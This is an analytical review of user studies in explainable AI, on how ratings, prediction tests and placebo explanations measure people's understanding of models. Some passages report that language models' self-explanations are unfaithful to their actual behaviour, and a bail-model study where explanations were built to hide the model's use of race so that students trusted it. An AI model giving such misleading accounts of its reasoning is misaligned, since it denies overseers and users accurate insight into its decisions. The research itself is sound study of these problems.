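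Chiaburu and colleagues used a filter that comes even closer to removing failures. They dropped the five of their 21 participants whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague. One such answer was "I don't know", which is an honest report of not understanding. If all five had scored zero on the prediction task, including them would have lowered the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.39 for branches and from 0.63 to 0.48 for water. They might well have scored above zero, so these lower figures are close to a worst case. The exclusion also mattered less for the study's main aim, which was to check whether a language model's scores tracked those of people who had engaged with the task.

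A fairer approach is to give everyone a fixed amount of practice and then let them all continue. Researchers can still use catch trials to exclude people who aren't paying attention. These trials require no insight. In Borowski and colleagues' version, for example, one query is a copy of a reference.

### When excluding people changes nothing

Researchers often repeat their analysis without the participants who failed attention checks, and take a similar result as a sign that carelessness wasn't a problem. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) did this in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, a study of 128 people recruited online. Participants saw seven charts and images that explain AI models, once without and once with an explanatory text written by a language model. Each time, they used five-point scales to rate how well they understood the AI model and how much they trusted its prediction.

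Only 75 of the 128 participants passed both attention checks and a question about honesty. The texts raised rated understanding by 0.38 points among those 75 and by 0.35 in the full sample. The gains in trust were 0.28 and 0.26, respectively. In an earlier sample of 63, of whom 41 passed, the gain in understanding was 0.43 with or without the people who failed.

These figures imply that the 53 people in the main sample who failed at least one check still reported an average gain in understanding of about 0.32 points. Random ratings would have produced an average gain close to zero. Most of these people may have been paying attention, and the checks may have been too strict. Or people may give higher ratings when there is a text on the page, whether or not they read it carefully.

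The time participants spent on each page suggests that the second possibility is at least part of the answer. One image, a heatmap of a circuit board with a suspected defect, came with about 200 words of text, which take around 50 seconds to read at a typical speed. The median time on that page was 14.8 seconds, including the time to give the ratings, compared with 16 seconds when the image was shown without the text. At least half of the participants therefore can't have read the text properly, but this image had the largest gain in rated understanding of all seven, at 0.53 points.

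Truss and colleagues warn against treating page time as a measure of mental effort, because the timer kept running while people gave their ratings or looked at other tabs. Both would make the recorded times longer, so they can't explain why the times were so short. In the earlier sample, the texts roughly doubled page time, so those participants probably read more of the texts.

### Experts and lay people

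Borowski and colleagues compared experts with lay people in their second laboratory experiment and found no significant difference (*p* = 0.44). They suggest that future studies may not need to recruit experts, which could save a lot of money. However, the experiment is weak evidence that the two groups are equal.

The *p*-value means that if the groups were equal, a difference at least this large would appear 44% of the time. It doesn't mean that equality is likely, because an experiment with only ten experts and 13 lay people can easily miss a real difference. Judging by the published margins of error, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 7 points with photographs and 10 with feature visualizations. A true gap between the groups of about 6 points with photographs, or 8 with feature visualizations, would therefore have had only an even chance of producing a statistically significant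 result.

To show that two groups are practically equal, researchers must choose the largest difference they consider unimportant and then show that the real difference is smaller. If that limit were 5 points and the standard deviation were 10, they would need roughly 70 people in each group for a good chance of success.

The definition of an expert was also broad, covering anyone familiar with convolutional neural networks, even if they had never worked with feature visualizations. The task was to match pictures, which gave experts little chance to use their knowledge. A specialist might do much better at noticing that the references fit two different concepts, or at thinking of an image that would distinguish them, but the experiment didn't test this.

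Expertise matters in some other studies. In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, the added texts helped people more if they said they used explanation tools less often. Each step up the scale of tool use reduced the gain in rated understanding by about 0.16 points, nearly half the average gain of 0.35. The gain in trust, by contrast, was larger among people who used AI frequently. The same texts could therefore look more or less helpful depending on who signed up.

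Knowing more about AI doesn't necessarily make people better judges of explanations. Truss and colleagues cite *The Who in XAI*, a 2024 study by Ehsan and colleagues, in which people with and without an AI background both put unwarranted faith in explanations that consisted of numbers.

Knowledge of the subject can matter too, but its effect is hard to predict. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews experiments on whether people accept an AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. It reports that people without expertise in a task tend to rely on the AI too much, especially when the task is complex. That fits the skin disease study, in which non-experts largely deferred to the AI. But the review also lists domain knowledge among the factors that made reliance less appropriate, citing a study by Morrison and colleagues of how people respond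 to incorrect explanations.

### Samples and intended users

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. About half acknowledged this as a limitation, and 45% set tasks unrelated to their participants' expertise. The experiments had 309 participants on average, enough to estimate a percentage to within about 6 points. But that precision applies only to the population sampled, so a large study of crowd workers doesn't show how radiologists, for example, would respond.

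Truss and colleagues had a similar mismatch. They wanted to know whether their texts would help people such as managers and auditors, who increasingly have to use explanations at work. Their participants averaged 32 years old, and 59% said they used tools for explaining AI models at least once a week, which is surprisingly high for a sample meant to represent non-specialists. The sample may have been unusual, or many people may have misunderstood the question. The recruitment rules were also meant to exclude people with doctorates, but five participants reported having one.

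Interpretability researchers are the main intended users of explanations of single units, and they may do better than crowd workers. The two researchers who took the earlier test with partly covered photographs did only slightly better than the crowd workers, but they had designed the test and aren't a representative sample. Paulo and Belrose, who themselves rated sparse autoencoder features, aren't representative either, and other people would probably score lower.

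Lay raters can also bias a comparison between labels toward simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues told workers to search online if they didn't know what a label such as "ground beetle" meant, but someone earning a third of a cent per image has little reason to do so. If raters can't tell a ground beetle from other beetles, "ground beetle" will score badly even when it is correct, while "insect" is affected much less. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that their study may favour simple descriptions for this reason and suggest recruiting specialists to rate technical ones.

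This might partly explain why the two labelling methods based on large language models, which tend to write detailed labels, did poorly. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because both also did worse than the winning method when SigLIP did the scoring instead of human raters. To measure the effect, researchers could ask a few entomologists to judge some of the same beetle photographs and compare their error rate with the crowd's 13%.

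## Ratings of an explanation compared with predictions of the model

The quickest way to test understanding is to ask participants to rate their own. Truss and colleagues did this and found higher ratings, but they didn't ask anyone to predict what the AI models would do, so the ratings can't show whether people who felt they understood more actually did. In studies that collected both ratings and predictions, the two were usually only loosely related.

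### Five kinds of explanation, tested and rated

Hase and Bansal ran 39 tests with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. Another used facts about a person, such as education, to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Each test used one of these tasks and one kind of explanation:

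- **LIME** listed five words or facts and how much each pushed the model's answer up or down.
- **Anchor** gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model would very probably give the same answer.
- **Prototype** showed the most similar of a set of examples that a specially built model had learned to compare inputs with.
- **Decision Boundary** changed the input step by step until the model's answer flipped.
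- **Composite** combined the other four.

In the forward simulation test, participants predicted the model's answers to the same new inputs before and after seeing explanations of 16 other examples.

In the counterfactual simulation test, participants predicted the model's answers to edited inputs, again in two rounds. They saw explanations of the model's answers to the original inputs only in the second round. Half of the edits changed the model's answer, so always predicting "no change" would score 50%.

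Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted the model's answers 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on incomes. The table gives the average gain in accuracy across both kinds of test, in percentage points. It also gives participants' average rating, from 1 to 7, of how well the explanations showed the reasons for the model's answers.

| Explanation | Gain, reviews | Rating, reviews | Gain, incomes | Rating, incomes |
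|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 4.8 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 5.1 |

Only LIME's gain on incomes was statistically significant (± 8.8 points). When Hase and Bansal regrouped the same answers by type of test, Prototype also produced a significant gain of 9.5 points (± 8.6) in counterfactual simulation. But that makes 20 comparisons at the 5% level, and on average one would look significant even if no explanation helped anyone. The forward test may also have understated how much the explanations helped, because participants couldn't look back at the examples and some said they struggled to remember what they had learned.

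Participants rated Composite second highest on the income task, where it barely improved their accuracy. They rated LIME highest on both tasks, although it clearly helped on only one. Ratings and accuracy gains correlate at about 0.5 on each task, but with only five methods, that could easily be chance.

Hase and Bansal also checked the link between ratings and correct predictions answer by answer. In the second round of the counterfactual test, participants rated each explanation and predicted the model's answer to the edited input. If ratings were a good guide to usefulness, participants should have predicted correctly more often after explanations they rated highly. A rise in the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on incomes.

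As Hase and Bansal point out, this doesn't rule out a relationship. At the top of those ranges, participants would be about 15 points more accurate after an explanation rated 6 than after one rated 3, and ratings would be quite useful. The analysis could also miss a real link because it tests whether the prediction was right, not whether the explanation improved it. If a participant already knew the answer and gave a useless explanation a low rating, the correct prediction would count as evidence against a link.

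One item shows how an explanation can give a reason for the model's answer without helping participants predict its answer to an edited review. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that label. The edited review began "A teary film" and had two other changes, and the model labelled it negative. Anchor's rule applies only to reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it implies nothing about the edited one. After seeing explanations of various kinds, participants got this item right only seven times out of 13.

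### When language models explain themselves

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, so an explanation can easily convince readers without helping them predict the model's other answers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested such explanations with follow-up questions in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who proved the theorems about intuition.) For each question, they asked what a reader would expect the model to answer, given its explanation, and then put the question to the model.

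Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and gives the explanation "all birds can fly". A reader would expect it to answer that sparrows, penguins and ostriches can fly too. The explanation implies nothing about bats, so a question about bats doesn't count. *Simulation precision* is the share of the counted questions on which the model answers as the explanation implies. If the model answers yes for sparrows but no for penguins and ostriches, precision is 1/3.

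*Simulation generality* measures how varied those questions are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions

One way to measure similarity is to divide the number of words two questions share by the number of different words they contain, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can sparrows fly?" and "Can penguins fly?" share one word out of three, as do the other pairs, so generality is 2/3. If the model had instead explained that "all eagles can fly", the reader could predict its answers only to questions such as "Can bald eagles fly?" and "Can golden eagles fly?" These share two words out of four, which lowers generality to 1/2. But the model would probably say yes to both, so precision would be 100%. An explanation can therefore be precise because it lets the reader predict answers to only a narrow range of questions.

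Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that require several facts to answer. Average precision was between 77% and 84%, depending on the model and on whether it wrote its reasoning before the answer or a justification afterwards. Neither order was clearly better.

These percentages don't show how much the explanations helped, because no group worked without them. Annotators also weren't quite predicting the model, because they were instructed to work out what follows from the explanation and to use their own knowledge only where the explanation left gaps. An annotator who was sure that GPT-4 knows about penguins would still have to answer "yes". Precision is therefore closer to a measure of the explanation's faithfulness than of a person's understanding.

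Chen and colleagues compared precision with plausibility by collecting four explanations for each question and having people rate them for factual correctness and logical coherence. The average correlation between precision and plausibility was 0.01 (0.02 when calculated from ranks). Different annotators' plausibility ratings correlated at 0.39, so the ratings were noisy but not random. That much noise would weaken a moderate correlation but wouldn't reduce it to almost zero.

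When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 said yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A rater has good reason to approve of this explanation, since it is coherent and gives relevant background. It would also lead a reader to predict that GPT-4 would say pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but when asked, GPT-4 said it isn't.

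The correlation was calculated across four explanations for the same question, all written by capable models and probably all fairly plausible. Raters might be better at telling a decent explanation from a terrible one. When Chen and colleagues forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, and people might well have found those justifications less plausible too. The correlation is more worrying for developers who train models on human approval, because they repeatedly choose between explanations that all look good.

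### More confidence, little more accuracy

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison without explanations, using the same set of yes-or-no questions. In their study, 28 volunteers tried to predict how GPT-4, described to them as a robot, would answer follow-up questions. Participants first saw only the original question and GPT-4's answer, and later also saw its explanation. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 each time.

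With the explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Each round had about 700 predictions, so the accuracy gain is about 14 more correct answers and could easily be due to chance. Some of the increase in both confidence and accuracy may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

Some explanations led participants to abandon a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic.

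Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions. Explanations improved the weaker one's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with two points for people. These gains may be inflated, because the language models could apparently decline to guess, and explanations may have led them to answer more often. The language models also seem to be poor substitutes for participants in this task, since they made the same yes-or-no prediction as people only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with annotators about as well as annotators agreed with each other, but those annotators followed rules about what an explanation implies, and rule-following is probably easier to imitate than guesswork.

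In both studies, reasoning written before the answer had no clear advantage over a justification written afterwards, although Hong and Roth's result comes from the language models. An explanation's persuasiveness was also a poor guide to how well people could predict the model from it. But Hong and Roth measured confidence, not plausibility, so they haven't replicated the near-zero correlation.

A larger study without human predictors is more favourable to self-explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, explained their answers to questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five language models then predicted the 18 models' answers for similar cases that differed in one or two details. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the predictors' errors. This percentage is the same quantity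 as *k* in the formula that corrects for guessing.

But when Mayne and colleagues swapped in an explanation by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain was still about nine-tenths as large. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a sensible account of the question that many models would share. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

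Making an explanation more fluent doesn't seem to improve predictions much either. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a plain template that quoted the sentence most important to the model's answer raised a language model's prediction accuracy by 10 to 17 points. When another language model rewrote highlighted evidence as one fluent sentence, accuracy rose by only about two points. The rewriting may have dropped useful information, but if so, the fluency didn't make up for the loss. No people rated the explanations in this study.

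### Explanations that are partly wrong

People usually can't tell how faithful an explanation is, so it matters whether their ratings still reflect how well they understand the model when the explanation is partly wrong. Baer and colleagues tested this with 200 participants and an invented AI whose rule the researchers knew exactly.

Each trial showed a jagged line with a peak or a valley hidden in it. The AI put lines with a peak in class A and lines with a valley in class B. The random wiggles in the rest of the line were about as large, so participants needed the explanation, a coloured heatmap, to find the peak or valley. The heatmap showed where to look but not which of the two was there. A quarter of the participants saw a heatmap centred on the right region. The others saw one shifted sideways, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that region.

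Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without it. Guessing would score 50%.

| Correctness of the explanation | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

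Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. Going from 100% to 85% could have changed accuracy by anything from a 15-point drop to a two-point rise, so the study doesn't settle whether small errors matter. The results rule out a further drop of ten points or more between 70% and 55%, but participants at 70% were already close to guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants scored at least 80%, while many others stayed near 50%. When explanations were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Worse explanations therefore lowered the average by reducing the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than by lowering everyone's score slightly. Because every participant saw a heatmap, the study can't show whether the worst heatmaps were useless or misleading.

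Ratings fell much less than accuracy. With fully correct explanations, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This fell to 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55% correctness, although the accuracy of both groups was barely better than chance.

Participants rated five statements about the explanations, including whether they were helpful and complete. The five ratings correlated with each other at between 0.65 and 0.83, but with participants' accuracy in predicting the AI at no more than 0.24 on average across the four groups. The ratings evidently measured something consistent other than the ability to predict the AI.

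Ratings correlated with accuracy at between 0.28 and 0.43 when explanations were fully correct, but mostly near zero in the other groups. At 70% and 55%, low correlations are to be expected because participants hardly differed in ability. The standard deviations of their accuracy were 12.5 and 13.1 points, and guessing on 20 trials would produce about 11 by luck alone. At 85%, participants did differ in ability, but most of the ratings still failed to track it. Comparing this group with the fully correct one gives the best evidence that ratings stop tracking accuracy when explanations are partly wrong, although with 51 people per group each correlation has a margin of error of up to about 0.27.

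Baer and colleagues also divided the participants who saw fully correct explanations into those who scored at least 80% and those who scored less. Correlations between ratings and accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.33 in the higher-scoring group and from −0.15 to 0.10 in the lower-scoring group. These groups are small, and splitting participants by accuracy distorts its correlation with ratings. But if the pattern is real, ratings are least informative about participants who haven't understood, the group researchers most need to identify.

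### Right predictions from a wrong rule

Prediction tests are also flawed, because people can predict a model's outputs well without correctly describing its rule. After the test, Baer and colleagues asked participants to describe the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 people who scored at least 80% with fully correct explanations, 12 correctly named peaks or valleys, nine described something else, such as a trend, and two gave no pattern. Lucky guessing can't explain the other 11 scores. Someone flipping a coin has about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more out of 20 right, so we would expect fewer than one such score among 51 people.

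Some of the 11 may have known the rule without being able to put it into words, because the shape of an abstract line, like a face, can be easier to recognise than to describe. Others may have learned to connect the shape under the coloured region with a class without forming any view about what the AI was doing.

A participant could also hold a false belief that usually gives the right answer. Suppose the AI chooses class A when the coloured part of the line contains a peak, but the participant thinks it does so when that part is higher than the rest. A peak usually makes that part higher, so the participant would do well in the test. They would go wrong when a peak sits in a low stretch of the line, and they would be mistaken about how to change the AI's answer. To expose the false belief, researchers need test lines on which the two rules give different answers.

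Of the participants with fully correct explanations, 45% understood the AI if understanding means predicting well, but only 24% did if it also requires being able to name the rule. A good prediction score is therefore evidence that someone can predict the AI's answers on inputs like those in the test. It is weaker evidence that they know why the AI answers as it does or could predict its behaviour on a new kind of input.

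The opposite mismatch also occurred. With 85% correct explanations, nine of the 17 people who named the right feature scored below 80%. Some may have known what to look for but been unable to find it because the heatmap was slightly off. The researchers also counted brief answers such as "peaks" as correct, which may have been generous. A written description is therefore a useful check on a prediction score, but neither is conclusive.

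### Readers who agree with each other

Many recent language models write out step-by-step reasoning before answering, and people may read it as an account of how the model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which steps affected later ones. They deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on school maths problems. If the model then wrote a very different sentence at a later point, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause of the original sentence at that point.

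The study had 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answer 50 questions each. Each question showed four earlier sentences and asked which one would change a later sentence if it were removed. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. They spent a median of 44 seconds on each question, so haste doesn't explain the result. Their expected performance was unrelated to their actual performance (a correlation of −0.09).

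Participants often agreed with each other, even when they were wrong. On half of the questions, at least 50% of them chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only about 40% of the time. Agreement can make a mistaken interpretation of a text look well founded, because raters who share it will all find it plausible.

One question shows why the task is so hard. In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. The later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that remark the model instead wrote a sentence about what to find first. A natural but incorrect choice is the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres.

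This example also suggests that the test may be too harsh. Deleting the sentence with the 60 metres changes little because the number is still in the problem. A reader who picks that sentence may be right about where the information appears and wrong only about what the model would write without it. The test also counts a change in the next sentence as important even if the model would still reach the same answer. Levy and colleagues have good evidence that people can't predict the effect of such deletions, but weaker evidence that people misunderstand the reasoning in every sense that matters to them.

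Accuracy also depended heavily on the model, at 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen-3. Qwen-3's result is below chance, which suggests that its text drew readers towards the wrong sentences.

### What ratings can measure

Ratings are the natural way to learn what users think and feel about an explanation. A prediction test can't show whether an explanation was tiring to read, or whether someone would choose to read another one. Participants are paid to study every explanation, but a doctor may stop reading a tedious one and so not benefit from it, even if it improved scores in the laboratory. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, which relies on prediction, lists helpfulness to users and well-judged trust among the qualities that its measure can miss.

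*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) argues that researchers should measure how predictable a system feels, alongside how useful or trustworthy it seems. It cites research in which people's ratings of a system's explainability correlated strongly with their trust in it but only modestly with their accuracy on a task. A researcher who wants to know whether people will trust a system, rather than whether they should, might therefore learn more from such ratings than from a prediction score.

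Ratings can also track quality when the differences are large and people can judge them. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) used a computer model to estimate how much different explanations would help someone find their way with only partial information. The explanations were sorted into bad, medium and good, and participants' helpfulness ratings rose by about 18 points with each step. People can imagine whether a set of directions would help them because they know what it is like to follow directions, but they have no comparable experience of being a neural network to draw on when they rate an explanation of one.

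High ratings and good judgement can go together for AI systems too. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether an AI's answers were correct. They generally became worse at spotting wrong answers as explanations became more convincing. But they found one format helpful in 72% of cases, and in those cases they told right answers from wrong ones better than when they found any other format helpful.

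People's ratings of their own understanding are not a reliable measure of what they understand. People give high ratings even to placebo explanations, which carry no useful information, and in the nutrition experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, preferences between explanations reversed when the task changed. An explanation can also lower ratings because it teaches people something. *Better Together?* (2024), a study of how novices discuss AI systems, cites research in which showing people a model's inner workings improved their measured understanding but lowered their own estimate of it. In another study it cites, people who got no explanation rated their understanding higher than people who got a faithful one. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports a case in which measured understanding rose but self-rated understanding didn't change significantly.

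A likely reason is that people overestimate how well they understand complicated things until they see the details. A drop in rated understanding could therefore be a sign of progress. *Better Together?* suggests also asking people how much relevant information they think there is. If that estimate rises while their rating of their own understanding falls, the explanation may have made them more aware of what they don't know.

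## High ratings for explanations that carry no information

Researchers can test what people respond to when they rate an explanation by removing its information, or making it misleading, and seeing whether the ratings fall. In some of these experiments the ratings hardly fell, while in others people seem to have found an empty explanation worse than no explanation.

### The copier and the salad

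The idea of a placebo explanation goes back to a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, which Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) describe in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. A researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% if told "because I'm in a rush", and 93% if told "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copier.

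Eiband and colleagues tried the same thing with a nutrition app. They divided 30 people into three equal groups and asked each person to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad. The first group saw no explanations. The second group saw placebo explanations, for example that they should enter the mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The third group read that the algorithm used these details to calculate figures such as her minimum calorie intake.

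| Out of ten people in each group | No explanation | Placebo | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The groups are too small to show that the placebo worked as well as the real explanations. Six people in the real group strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three in the placebo group. Even the difference between four salads and none could be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.09).

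The placebo texts also weren't completely empty. One included a promise that users would "reach the best result with the recommendation", and the four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. The "real" explanations described an algorithm that didn't exist, because the researchers had set the recommendations in advance. Neither kind of text was true, but they differed in how much detail they gave.

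### Chess puzzles and pensions

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, also tested what people had learned. They had 108 crowd workers practise chess puzzles based on two tactics, forks and pins. (In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once.) When someone made a wrong move, the program recommended the right one. One group got only the recommendation. A second also got a placebo, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third got what the researchers call an actionable explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Participants then tried up to five puzzles without help.

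The score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so quick solutions with few mistakes scored highest. The average was 0.129 after actionable explanations, 0.110 after no explanation and 0.102 after placebos. For someone who solved a puzzle in the minimum two moves, these scores correspond to about 30, 41 and 48 seconds. Only the difference between actionable explanations and placebos was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02).

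Despite this difference, the three groups gave similar ratings for their satisfaction with the practice and the program, and for how much the program's explanations had helped. The placebo group was no more satisfied than the group without explanations, and if anything its average satisfaction was lower. The paper's data don't support the claim in its abstract that most explanations will increase satisfaction whatever their quality. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

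The test scores are also limited because the researchers dropped 163 of the 371 test attempts (44%), in which the participant didn't finish, took more than five minutes or made more than ten mistakes. The scores therefore describe only attempts that went fairly well, and probably leave out many by people who had learned nothing.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) repeated the comparison with 189 new participants and a different task. Participants chose the age at which an imaginary person should start claiming a US Social Security pension to receive the most money over their lifetime. A typical placebo was "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The actionable version said that the person had a long lifespan and should file later to increase the monthly payments.

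In the test, participants missed the best age by an average of 2.5 years after actionable explanations, 2.9 after none and 3.1 after placebos. Errors were significantly smaller after actionable explanations than after placebos (*p* = 0.0025). Yet participants were equally satisfied with the program whether it gave placebos or actionable explanations. The researchers narrowly ruled out a difference of more than half a point on the seven-point scale (*p* = 0.048).

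The placebo group was again no more satisfied than the group without explanations, but this was a weak test. The researchers asked the group without explanations only about the practice section, for example whether it had prepared them well. Everyone saw the correct ages after each practice scenario, so they had good reason to be satisfied regardless of the texts.

The two experiments therefore support the claim that satisfaction ratings can fail to distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one, but not the broader claim that people prefer any explanation to none.

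### Charts with random numbers

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) used a placebo to interpret people's choices instead of their ratings. In the study, 796 crowd workers compared two models that predicted Airbnb prices and chose the one they thought would be more accurate on new listings. A bar chart for each model showed how much weight it gave to features such as the number of bedrooms. The placebo group saw random weights.

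The researchers used a set of 19 features and a larger set with eight more. With the larger set, participants chose correctly this often:

| Source of the weights | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| SHAP (splits each prediction into contributions from the features) | 69.5% |
| Random numbers | 60.2% |
| Lasso regression | 54.3% |
| Ridge regression | 46.7% |

Lasso and ridge regression are simple models that add up weighted features, so their weights serve as the explanation. Lasso looks slightly helpful compared with guessing, but harmful compared with random numbers.

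The placebo group, who saw random charts, probably scored 60% because they also saw how far off each model had been on one past listing. Choosing the model with the smaller error would have been right six times out of ten with the larger feature set and five times out of ten with the smaller one, close to the group's actual scores of 60.2% and 49.5%. Participants were warned that the smaller error wouldn't always belong to the better model, but with nothing else to go on, many may have relied on it anyway.

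SHAP's nine-point lead over the placebo may not all come from its explanations. The two models in the SHAP comparison had accuracy scores of 0.65 and 0.29 on the test listings, while the two ridge models scored 0.61 and 0.46. The wider gap may have made the better model easier to recognise in the SHAP trials.

### Explanations that hide the problem

Ratings can depend strongly on an explanation's content and still be misleading. For *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which facts a model should and shouldn't use when advising judges on whether to release defendants on bail. The students most wanted it to leave out race and gender and to include earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and left out the other two.

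Forty-one of the students saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and were asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each explanation was a set of if-then rules that gave the same answer as the model for 97% to 99% of defendants.

| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the court record | 10% |
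| Explanation with none of these | 70% |
| Explanation with the court record only | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are very large. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared. A model that worked as the last explanation described would have met their standards, and they had no way of knowing that the actual model worked differently, so they weren't being careless.

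An explanation can match a model that uses race without mentioning race, because other features can stand in for it. For example, if everyone in one postcode is of one race and everyone in the next is of another, a rule about postcodes gives the same answers as a rule about race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can use such substitutes to match a model perfectly while hiding the feature the model uses.

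A student who memorised the last explanation could also correctly predict the model's decisions for 98% of ordinary defendants while believing that the model did not use race. A researcher could expose the mistake by changing only a defendant's race and asking the student what the model would decide.

Letting people ask questions may also help. In a small follow-up, six other students could explore different explanations, including ones organised by race and gender, and only one trusted the model.

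### Believing wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) studied whether explanations of image classifiers lead people to accept wrong answers. The paper's tests, also called HIVE, compare different kinds of visual explanation, and 950 crowd workers took them. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and an explanation of the model's prediction, then judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the predicted species' name so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about birds.

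Participants accepted 66% to 76% of correct predictions and 54% to 67% of wrong ones across four explanation methods. They were worst at telling the two apart with ProtoTree, which compares the photograph with parts of training photographs one step at a time. With it, they accepted 66% of correct predictions and 63% of wrong ones. They did better with ProtoPNet, which matches parts of the photograph to parts of training photographs, accepting 73% of correct predictions and 54% of wrong ones.

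Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust predictions even when these are wrong. But every participant saw an explanation, so the study can't show how many wrong predictions people would have accepted without one. If people told only that an AI had identified the bird also accepted 60% of its answers, the explanations wouldn't be the cause. The researchers left out a group without explanations because, with the species names hidden, it would have had no relevant information. That reason makes more sense for their other main task, in which participants had to pick the correct prediction out of four and would have scored 25% by guessing.

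The explanations gave participants little help in finding the model's mistakes. In the four-way task, when the model's prediction was wrong, participants picked the correct option only 26% to 32% of the time. Even so, on average, they said that a model without explanations would have to be 6% more accurate before they would use it for low-risk tasks, and 11% more accurate for high-risk ones.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

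In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named people's tendency to overestimate their understanding of complicated things the illusion of explanatory depth. It may also inflate ratings of explanations. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learn to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rate how well they understand 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener.
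3. They write a step-by-step explanation of how four of these things work.
4. They answer a question that requires understanding the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rate their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of a mechanism lower after trying to explain it. They overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

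People may make this mistake because they answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who can pair a phone with a speaker may feel they know how Bluetooth works.

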